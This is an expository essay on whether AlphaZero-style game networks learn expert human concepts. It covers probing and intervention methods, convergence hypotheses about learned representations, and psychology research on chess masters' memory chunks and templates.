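# Do systems that match expert human performance rely on expert human concepts?

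## The question, and how game-playing networks work

AlphaZero is a program that DeepMind wrote in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its designers gave it the rules of each game but no opening books, strategic advice or records of human games. It learned by playing against itself (self-play), starting with random moves and adjusting itself according to the results. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess engine, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

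Human experts use concepts when they play. A concept here is a reusable way of sorting situations that helps solve a task. For example, a chess master sorts positions into those where the king is safe and those where it is in danger, and plays differently in each. Nobody taught AlphaZero to sort positions this way, but it may have learned to. By contrast, programmers wrote the features that the 2016 version of Stockfish used to score positions, such as king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. If AlphaZero has something like the concept of king safety, it found it independently of human play.

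McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose AlphaZero for this reason in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Researchers had already found human-like concepts in other neural networks, but those networks had learned from human-made data, sometimes labelled with human categories, and none of them outperformed people.

AlphaZero's moves give hints both for and against the idea that it relies on human concepts. During self-play it discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings and played each of them often. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go the same way, discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later favored previously unknown variations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners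 learn, only late in training. They also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it. All of this evidence concerns the moves the programs play, and human observers named the patterns in them. Finding out how a network distinguishes positions internally requires knowing what it computes.

### How an AlphaZero-style program works

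Game programs have traditionally had two parts, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) calls a search function and an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation function gives each position a score. AlphaZero keeps this division but replaces the handwritten evaluation function with a neural network.

In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, the network receives the board as a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. Twelve mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand in the current position. Others hold the seven preceding positions, castling rights, repetitions, move counters and whose turn it is. No grid gives the total value of the pieces or marks a king as exposed.

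The input then passes through 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. To do this, the layer computes a correction for each square from the previous layer's activations at that square and those nearby, adds it to the previous activations, and sets any negative result to zero. Because each layer combines information only from nearby squares, the network needs several layers to combine information from opposite corners of the board.

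The last layer produces two outputs. The policy, **p**, assigns a probability to each possible move. The value, *v*, estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. Normally it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores future moves under the network's guidance. For every move it considers, the search keeps three numbers: the probability *P* that the policy gave the move, the count *N* of how often the search has tried it, and the average value *Q* of the positions it led to. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the largest

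*Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2, and take the constant of proportionality as 1. After five visits to A, its bonus *U* is 0.1, while B, which has not been visited, has a bonus of 0.2. The search therefore tries B next unless A's average value is more than 0.1 higher than B's. This lets the search try the likely moves first without relying on the policy completely. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once and averages the resulting value into *Q* for every move along the path. After a set number of simulations (McGrath and colleagues used 800 per move in training), the program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one.

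Training uses the search to improve the network. Beginning with random parameters, the program plays both sides of a game and stores three things for each position: the position itself, the move probabilities **π** that the search arrived at, and the game's eventual result *z*. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games to train the network on. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. Nothing in the formula rewards resemblance to human thinking. If a human concept appears in the activations, it either helps to predict moves and results or accompanies something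 that does.

That argument holds only for self-play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network on positions from 10 million human games, scored by Stockfish 16, whose evaluation descends from human rules of thumb. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a network that learned to imitate human players. Either network could have inherited a human concept from its training data, so finding one there is much weaker evidence that a separate learner would develop it.

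### A few terms from chess and Go

In chess, material is the total value of a side's pieces. By the usual convention, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Players worked out these values as a rough guide to which exchanges are favorable; they are not part of the rules. King safety is how well a king is protected from attack. It has no agreed formula, but it depends on the surrounding pawns, open lines and which enemy pieces are close.

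Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. The empty points directly next to a stone, or to a connected group of stones, are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty is captured and leaves the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, which the opponent cannot fill at the same time. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while it is still on the board.

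Some of these concepts are closer to the rules than others. Go's capture rule depends on liberties, so it would be strange if a competent Go program had nothing corresponding to them. Material and living groups are a step further from the rules, and king safety is further still. A match between program and expert would be surprising for concepts that far from the rules.

### Encoded, used, organised alike

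Saying that AlphaZero "has" the concept of king safety can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the network encodes the concept, meaning that a researcher can read it out of the network's activations. For this purpose, McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number, for instance 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They then look for a simple weighted sum of activations that predicts the number. The sum must be simple because the board already contains all the information about the position, and a complex enough function could compute almost any concept from the raw input. A layer cannot add to that information, but it can put it into a form that is easy to read. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation and does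 not establish cause.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that altering the concept's internal trace changes the network's moves or evaluation in the expected way. If researchers strengthened the trace of "my king is in danger", a network that used the concept should rate the position lower and favour defensive moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) run experiments of this type. They remove one component from a network's activations, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how the probability of a given move changes.

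A further claim is that the network organises its whole set of concepts as an expert does. A network could use both material and king safety but combine them differently. An expert might count material first and treat an exposed king as a reason to override the count. The network might combine both into a broader quantity that has no name in chess, such as how many useful moves each side will have ten moves from now. Finding that the network uses every concept on a list would not reveal this difference, because people made the list and left out whatever they have no word for.

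### Why equal play does not settle the matter

A program that chooses the same moves as an expert may not be choosing them in the same way, as a simple chess endgame shows.

A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes a queen, which usually decides the game. Suppose Black has a pawn on h5, four moves from the end, and White has only a king and is to move. Chess books teach a shortcut for telling whether the king can catch the pawn, using an imaginary square with corners at h5, h1, d1 and d5, so that the pawn's path forms one side. If the king can step into the square on this move, it catches the pawn; otherwise the pawn gets through. The king can do this from c5 but not from b5. Playing out every sequence of moves also gives the answer, without using the square. The two procedures agree wherever White's king starts, as long as Black's king is too far away to interfere.

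Putting White's king on h8, a white pawn on c6 and Black's king on a6 gives a famous study that Richard Réti published in 1921. White's king is two moves too late to enter the square, so by the shortcut Black should win, but playing out the moves gives a draw. White's king moves down the diagonal through g7, f6 and e5, approaching both pawns at once. If Black pushes the pawn, White's king reaches its own pawn in time and both sides get a queen. If Black stops to deal with White's pawn, White's king gains the two moves it needed.

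A shortcut program and a calculating program would give the same answers on ten thousand ordinary pawn races. Looking for concepts inside the programs might not reveal the difference either. In every ordinary race, the king can enter the square exactly when it can catch the pawn, so a researcher could easily read "the king can enter the square" out of the calculating program, even though that program does not use the square. Only positions like Réti's distinguish the two conditions.

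Game-playing networks differ from human players in unusual positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which plays without search, falls from a rating of 2750 towards amateur level when the pieces on the back rank start in random places. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a strategy that beats a top Go network playing without search but loses to human amateurs.

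### Matching experts, exceeding them, and the part that search plays

A program that matches human experts might do so by using their concepts. It is less clear whether a program that far surpasses them does the same. Press and Golubev (2026) observe in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that modern engines often choose moves whose ideas people find hard to understand, which could be a sign that the engines use concepts humans lack. But a program could also outplay everyone with ordinary human concepts, by weighing them more accurately or by looking at more positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's 70 million but far more than any person could.

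So it matters a good deal whether "AlphaZero" means the network or the network together with its search. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. Ruoss and colleagues had several programs play a tournament among themselves, with and without search:

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 search simulations |
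|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. AlphaZero's full program rated 693 points above its policy alone, which means it would be expected to score about 98% against it. These ratings are not comparable with human ratings. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rated 2,299 against other programs on the chess site Lichess but 2,895 against people there. The gap is larger in Go. AlphaGo Zero's network alone rated 3,055, a little below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the same network rated 5,185.

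Most of the systems that researchers have examined are superhuman only with search, but the researchers examine the network alone. McGrath and colleagues do this deliberately, to capture the "intuitive" side of play without the calculation. Any human concepts in AlphaZero's network would therefore belong to the weaker component of a superhuman system, and some of what makes the system superhuman may lie in the search, where nobody has looked for human concepts. The newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues study is a partial exception, because it plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, without search. The full engines are much stronger, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their computer-list ratings for April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

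### Which human concepts?

The term "expert human concepts" is ambiguous. It may mean the vocabulary of chess and Go books, such as material, king safety and living groups. It may also mean the patterns experts hold in memory, such as chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that a master recognises as one unit and often has no name for.

Most studies of networks use chess players' vocabulary, which is not very exact, because researchers must label positions before they can look for a concept in the network. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, argue that chess literature has no systematic formal account of its concepts and often describes strategy in intuitive language. McGrath and colleagues instead used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. Their "king safety" is the score Stockfish 8 computes under that name, which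 is a programmer's approximation of what a master means by it. A network's match to that score, whether close or poor, therefore doesn't establish whether the network has patterns resembling a master's chunks.

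## Theoretical arguments for and against shared concepts

If AlphaZero shares concepts with chess masters, the most likely reason is the game itself. Some ways of sorting positions may be so useful that every strong player ends up with them. Researchers have made similar arguments about the world in general, most fully in the natural abstraction hypothesis and the Platonic representation hypothesis. The case against them is that a problem usually has many solutions, and that people and networks work under very different limits.

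### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It starts from the premise that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away from it. For example, someone predicting how a box of gas will affect the rest of the room needs little more than the gas's temperature and pressure, not the state of every molecule. Wentworth claims that the concepts people normally use are short summaries like these, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones.

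The idea also applies to chess, where "far away" can mean later in time. A knight's exact square may stop mattering within a few moves, while an extra rook usually still matters thirty moves later. A program that learns to predict results should therefore learn to track material, even if it isn't explicitly taught to.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concepts translate into another's. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, which represents a concept. Bob's variable may be nothing like Alice's, because two theories can make the same predictions with different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

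She has that guarantee exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Bob's variable has to meet this condition too.
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ without the other.

Temperature meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the molecular states of two separate parts of a gas in equilibrium, either one is enough to determine the temperature, and the two share no other information.

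The proof starts from redundancy, which makes Λ something that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Everything they have in common must pass through Bob's variable, so his variable determines Λ. Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and the guarantee covers those choices only if Λ can be worked out from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the translation.

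The theorem does not settle whether game-playing programs share concepts with human experts. Many sets of observations have no variable that meets both conditions. Where one exists, Bob's variable determines it, but the function connecting them could be very complicated, so a weighted sum of activations might not recover the variable. The theorem also requires the two agents to agree in their predictions, but a superhuman program and a master often disagree about who is winning.

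### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) starts from trained networks and proposes that those with different designs, data and goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. First, training on many tasks narrows the options, because fewer internal representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. Second, larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with size, which would stop large networks from using their spare capacity on eccentric solutions. AlphaZero's training formula includes a term that explicitly favours simplicity by keeping the parameters small.

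To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues ask whether two networks treat the same items as similar. Applied to chess, the method would take a set of *n* positions and find, for each position *i*, the *k* others whose activations are closest to it in network A, then do the same in network B. If *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours, the score is

*s* = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

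If the networks share four of every ten neighbours on average, the score is 0.4. The measure doesn't require human labels or the same number of activations in each network.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks this way and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision networks with language networks, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Language networks that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement 1. They leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

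They also give a mathematical argument, for networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the similarity such a network assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would produce. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these quantities are the same for images and for text, and the two networks end up with the same similarities. Colours give some support. Huh and colleagues derived distances between colours from which ones occur together in images, and separately from networks trained on text, and both roughly matched the distances people perceive.

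AlphaZero doesn't learn in this way, so the derivation does not cover it. Huh and colleagues also restrict their general argument to systems that must do well on many tasks, since a special-purpose system might find shortcuts that don't reflect reality. Chess is arguably one task, but a single network has to handle openings, attacks on the king and endgames, and a trick that works in only one of them would not be enough to play well.

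### Tests of convergence in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some scores of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. For one common measure that compares all pairwise similarities, the correlation between the networks' similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the whole arrangement.

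Vision and language networks share fewer neighbours when there are more items to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the image and caption comparison with far larger collections. The networks shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but 0.8% among 15 million. Both networks might match a picture of a car with the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still shared 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to a point, so information missing from the captions can't fully explain the disagreement.

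In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disputed Gröger and colleagues' claim that the convergence is only local. They linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and found that more capable networks agreed more on which items were linked. Agreement weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local test. They also found that the correction Gröger and colleagues used can remove a real trend, and they regard convergence of the whole arrangement as an open question.

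There is good evidence that image and text networks sort things alike at a coarse level, but poor evidence that they share fine distinctions. Players of a board game are probably more like the pairs of vision networks, since they all see the same board, though differences in their design may still matter. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict how actions change a simulated environment, such as a maze or a table with a block to push. Each network received its images through a different pretrained vision system. Most came to resemble a reference network during training, but the one that used ResNet, an older, convolutional type of vision system, did not. It was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so it is hard to tell whether its design or its lack of skill explains the difference. In the maze,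 though, it planned slightly better than three of the others and still resembled the reference least.

### Do vision networks also converge on human vision?

All of these studies compare networks with other networks. Two networks could agree closely and both differ from people.

Some of the evidence does concern people. Huh and colleagues point out that the early layers of vision networks detect edges at particular angles, as cells in biological visual systems do. They also note that measures of image similarity taken from networks often agree with human judgments, even when the networks weren't trained for that.

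Other studies suggest the opposite. *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Thomas Fel and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of an image that 84 networks relied on to recognise an object with records of the parts people use. The most accurate networks were becoming less like people in the parts they relied on. Training networks to rely on the parts people use, as well as to name the object, improved accuracy. The human strategy was therefore compatible with high accuracy, but training for accuracy alone had been leading networks away from it.

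*Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared the mistakes that neural networks and people make when classifying images. Networks with quite different training tended to misclassify the same images, while people misclassified different ones. Networks often came closer to people when trained on much larger collections of images, so part of the gap may come from too little data. Still, the networks' agreement with each other did not reliably predict their agreement with people.

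### Why human concepts might be special

Even for the pawn race in the previous section, two procedures agreed in every ordinary case, and far more could do so for a whole game. The bias towards simple solutions should rule out many of them, but a procedure that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person.

People can hold only a few things in mind at once and have to explain their ideas to each other, which shapes the concepts they use. The conventional chess piece values, for example, are small whole numbers that are easy to remember, teach and add up during a game. Nothing pushes a network to round its numbers, give a bishop the same value in every position, or keep to quantities that a person could calculate at the board.

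A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that the best summary depends on what its user cares about, unless the summary can keep everything relevant. Human chess concepts leave out a great deal, so this argument would apply to them.

Concepts also vary among people, whose brains are nearly the same. Another commenter gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who could cross the same sea as Westerners using different concepts. They keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes did not exist, and the navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye view of a modern chart.

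A reply in the same discussion defends a narrower version of the hypothesis. Not every mind uses every natural abstraction, since people who live near the equator may have no concept of snow. But on this view natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will have the same one, not slightly different ones. This version is easier to defend but harder to test, because a chess program with no concept of king safety would not refute it. A program whose concept of king safety differed slightly from the human one would count against it.

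A person can follow a ladder in Go one move at a time for as long as it runs, but a network without search must reach an answer in a fixed number of layers. This may be part of the reason AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late. A concept that works throughout self-play can also fail outside it, as the strange defeats of superhuman Go programs suggest.

### Concepts people have and concepts they could learn

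A program might use concepts that no human player has but that a human player could learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two claims about shared concepts. Universality of learned concepts is the claim that all sufficiently large networks, and perhaps all minds, develop the same concepts, possibly only if they share an environment or a task. The natural abstraction and Platonic representation hypotheses are versions of this claim. Universality of learnable concepts is the weaker claim that people can understand a machine's concepts given the right explanation, even if they would never have come up with those concepts themselves.

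The weaker claim could also be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a machine's behaviour but that people could never grasp. They conjecture, without giving an argument, that people with enough time, good explanations and memory aids could understand most or all of what matters in such a machine. They require the explanation to be short compared with the network and its length not to grow with the number of examples it covers, which rules out a list of every position with the network's evaluation beside it.

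Showing that a chess master can learn AlphaZero's concepts would provide little evidence about whether AlphaZero already has a master's concepts.

### What each view predicts for a self-taught player

Board games are a favourable case for convergence. They have few kinds of objects and fixed rules, and both players see everything. The condition that each observation corresponds to exactly one state of the world holds almost perfectly for chess positions but fails for images and captions. A person and a program also start with the same division of the board into squares and pieces, whereas in the open world even the basic divisions can be disputed. Shared concepts in chess would therefore be modest evidence about concepts such as justice, which depend on human history and instincts as well as on the situation. If a program and a master differ even in chess, that is a bigger problem for the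 convergence view, although its defenders could answer that chess is too narrow a task.

The two views lead to different expectations about what researchers should find inside a program like AlphaZero:

| Evidence | If concepts converge | If concepts diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading human concepts out of activations | Simple sums predict them accurately, in networks of different designs | Simple sums predict them roughly, because they correlate with something else |
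| Altering a concept's internal trace | Moves and evaluations change as an expert would expect | They change little, or in unexpected ways |
| Features found without human labels | Experts recognise most of the important ones | Many important ones have no human name |
| Stronger networks | The match with human concepts improves or levels off | The match peaks and then declines |
| Unusual positions | The network's version of a concept still agrees with the expert's | The two versions come apart |

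The first row distinguishes the two views least. Under either view, a network that predicts well is likely to contain something correlated with human concepts, because those concepts help predict who will win. The important evidence here is how accurately the network matches them, especially concepts only distantly related to the rules of the game.

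## Memory experiments with expert players

Chess books record the concepts that masters can name. To find out what else masters know, psychologists have mostly tested their memory. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players an unfamiliar position and then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. The players saw the position for 2 to 15 seconds, according to Gobet and Charness (2006) in *Expertise in Chess*. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, and scores dropped sharply below master level. Memory doesn't account for all of this, since, as de Groot pointed out, a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up the average position from master games.

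De Groot found few differences in how far masters and weaker players looked ahead, so memory seemed a better clue to what makes a master. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong club player (Class A in the American rating system) and a beginner. They took positions from games between advanced players, showed each position for five seconds and counted the pieces the player replaced correctly on the first attempt. They also randomly shuffled the pieces in some positions.

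| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame, 24 to 26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame, 12 to 15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Shuffled middlegame | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

On average, the master did slightly worse than the beginner on the shuffled boards, although a generally better memory would have helped there too.

The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 de Groot reported. Chase and Simon attributed the gap to their choice of positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained of not getting the "sense" of these. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, the master recalled an average of 81% of the pieces. The master recognised the games that four of the nine came from, but recalled those four only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so remembering particular games can't explain the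 result.

### Finding chunks in pauses and glances

Sixteen separate pieces are far more than short-term memory can hold, so Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered them in chunks. Players recognise pieces too quickly to describe how they do it, so Chase and Simon used a second task to work out where one chunk ended and the next began. In this task, the position stayed in view and the player copied it onto another board, looking back as often as necessary.

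Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. When players placed two pieces without looking back in between, the gap was rarely longer than two seconds. When they did look back, it averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore used two seconds as the cutoff in the memory task, where there were no glances to count. They treated pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk, and a longer pause as the start of a new one.

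They checked this by noting, for each pair of successive pieces, whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Then they compared how often each combination of these relations occurred. The recall and copying tasks put the boundaries in similar places. Pairs that players recalled in quick succession closely resembled pairs that they copied in a single glance (a correlation of 0.89) and did not resemble pairs picked at random from the board (−0.03). Pairs with a long pause between the two pieces looked much like random ones (0.87).

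Most of the master's chunks were stock arrangements. Of 77 chunks from 14 positions, 47 contained a chain of pawns. Others contained a castled king behind its pawns, two rooks defending each other, or pieces still on the back rank. Chase and Simon also identified the 18 strongest attacks in these positions. In 11 of them, the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk.

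Some of these chunks overlap with concepts from chess books. A castled king behind unmoved pawns, for instance, is a standard example of king safety. But the chunk is a single arrangement of pieces, and the concept of king safety also applies to many others, including ones the player has never seen.

### Chunking theory and template theory

Chase and Simon built chunking theory to explain how a master with an ordinary short-term memory could recall so much of a real position but so little of a shuffled one. In their account, years of play and study leave the master with a huge number of familiar patterns, or chunks, in long-term memory. When looking at a board, the master only has to hold a label for each chunk in short-term memory, and then uses the labels to retrieve the patterns while rebuilding the position. Some chunks also bring to mind moves that tend to be good when the pattern is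 present, which is how the theory explains skill as well as memory, and why a chunk counts as a concept.

The usual estimate is that a master has about 50,000 chunks, roughly as many as the words a college-educated person knows. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reports that the original calculation gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000, and that a later one went as high as 300,000. Nobody has counted chunks directly, so researchers estimate how many a computer simulation would need to recall positions as well as a master does.

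One of the theory's predictions failed in the first experiment. Chase and Simon expected the master to recall bigger chunks than the two weaker players, but about the same number of them. The master's first chunk in middlegame positions was bigger, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3.

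Later experiments raised more problems for the idea that the labels sit in short-term memory. If they did, a distracting task between seeing the board and rebuilding it should wipe them out, but it barely affected masters' recall. Masters could also look at several boards one after another and then recall them all.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, examined how players recall several boards. Their template theory keeps the idea of chunks but adds that the chunks a player meets most often develop into templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary from game to game. It usually represents a type of position that arises from a familiar opening.

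In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon give an example of a template with a core of 13 pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4, a white knight on c3, and a black bishop on g7 behind a pawn on g6. One slot holds the piece on g1, in this case White's king, and another holds the square of a white rook, here e1. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. With five slots filled, the template covers 18 pieces but takes up only one place in short-term memory. The player can keep the template's label in short-term memory during a distracting task or, given about eight seconds, build a lasting route to the template in long-term memory.

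Gobet and Simon implemented the theory in a computer program called CHREST. To learn from grandmasters' games, it scans squares on the board, takes in the pieces nearby and adds new patterns, called chunks, to a branching network. To recall a position, it scans the board in the same way and outputs the pieces in every chunk it matches. In one set of simulations with a simplified version, each doubling of the number of chunks raised the share of pieces recalled by about the same number of percentage points.

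Gobet and Simon also compared the program's predictions about timing with the recall of 20 players who saw positions for between 1 and 60 seconds. After one second, masters remembered about as much as players one class below them did after ten, and after three seconds the masters were close to their best. CHREST matched these results well. A player who already has a template for the position has little left to learn after the first few seconds.

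### Recall of random positions

Stronger chess players recall shuffled positions slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that had used shuffled positions, mostly as a control. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would come up about once in 600 tries. The advantage was about one more piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five more in positions from real games. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. Textbooks repeated its finding that masters have no advantage on shuffled boards, but with only three players, it could hardly have detected a small one.

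*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers material beyond chess, including shuffled bridge hands, musical notes and lines of computer code. Experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data to measure the effect, expertise and recall had an average correlation of 0.41, or 0.42 for games alone. The overall figure fell to 0.29 when Sala and Gobet corrected for small studies that may have gone unpublished because they found nothing. The effect is therefore reliable but moderate at most.

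Chunking theory can explain this result. Shuffling breaks up the overall position but leaves a few pairs and trios of pieces in familiar arrangements by chance. Someone who knows 50,000 small patterns will spot more of these than someone who knows 1,000. CHREST behaves this way. Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015) point out in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* that it predicted the advantage when most researchers believed there was none.

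According to other theories, masters remember a position by a high-level description, or schema, such as "an Italian opening with White pressing on the white squares". A shuffled position doesn't come from an opening or reflect a plan, so such a description can't help a master remember it. If masters relied only on these descriptions, they should recall shuffled positions no better than weaker players do.

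The psychologists Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang objected that ordinary shuffled boards keep some of the structure of chess, since each side still has one king and no more than eight pawns. They predicted that the experts' advantage would disappear if every type of piece were equally likely to appear. CHREST predicted a smaller advantage, because familiar patterns would appear by chance less often. Gobet and a colleague, Andrew Waters, tested this and found a smaller advantage, close in size to the one CHREST predicted.

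Familiar patterns that arise by chance may not be the whole explanation. Masters don't seem to guess more freely, since they misplace no more pieces than weaker players do. But they know the board itself better, and are better than novices at telling whether a square such as e4 is white or black. Players also notice arrangements that mean nothing in chess, such as three white pawns on a diagonal.

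Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, scanned the brains of 11 grandmasters and international masters as they looked for repeats in a series of boards. Shuffled boards produced more activity than normal ones in some frontal and parietal areas, including part of a network that other researchers had linked to deliberate grouping. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that masters actively search a shuffled board for structure. On this view, their advantage comes from effort as well as automatic recognition.

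These results show that masters must have something besides high-level descriptions, but not that they lack such descriptions. Chassy and Gobet cite an experiment by Nancy Cooke and colleagues in which players recalled a position better if they received a description of it before they saw the board, but not if they received it afterwards. The Psychonomic Society article *knowledge is still power* reports on a study by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that strategic knowledge accounts for part of experts' advantage. One of its examples is the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour of square as several of its own pawns. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop without sharing any visible pattern, so a store of familiar pictures would not be enough to recognise it.

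### What a chunk contains

The estimate of 50,000 chunks depends on whether masters store the same pattern separately for different parts of the board. For example, a White king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 has the same shelter as a Black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. A master might store these as one chunk or as two. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued for one, which would cut the estimate by at least half. The answer also affects any comparison with a program, because a chunk that records how pieces attack and defend each other, wherever they stand, is already close to a concept in a chess book, while one that records exact squares is more like a memorized picture of the position.

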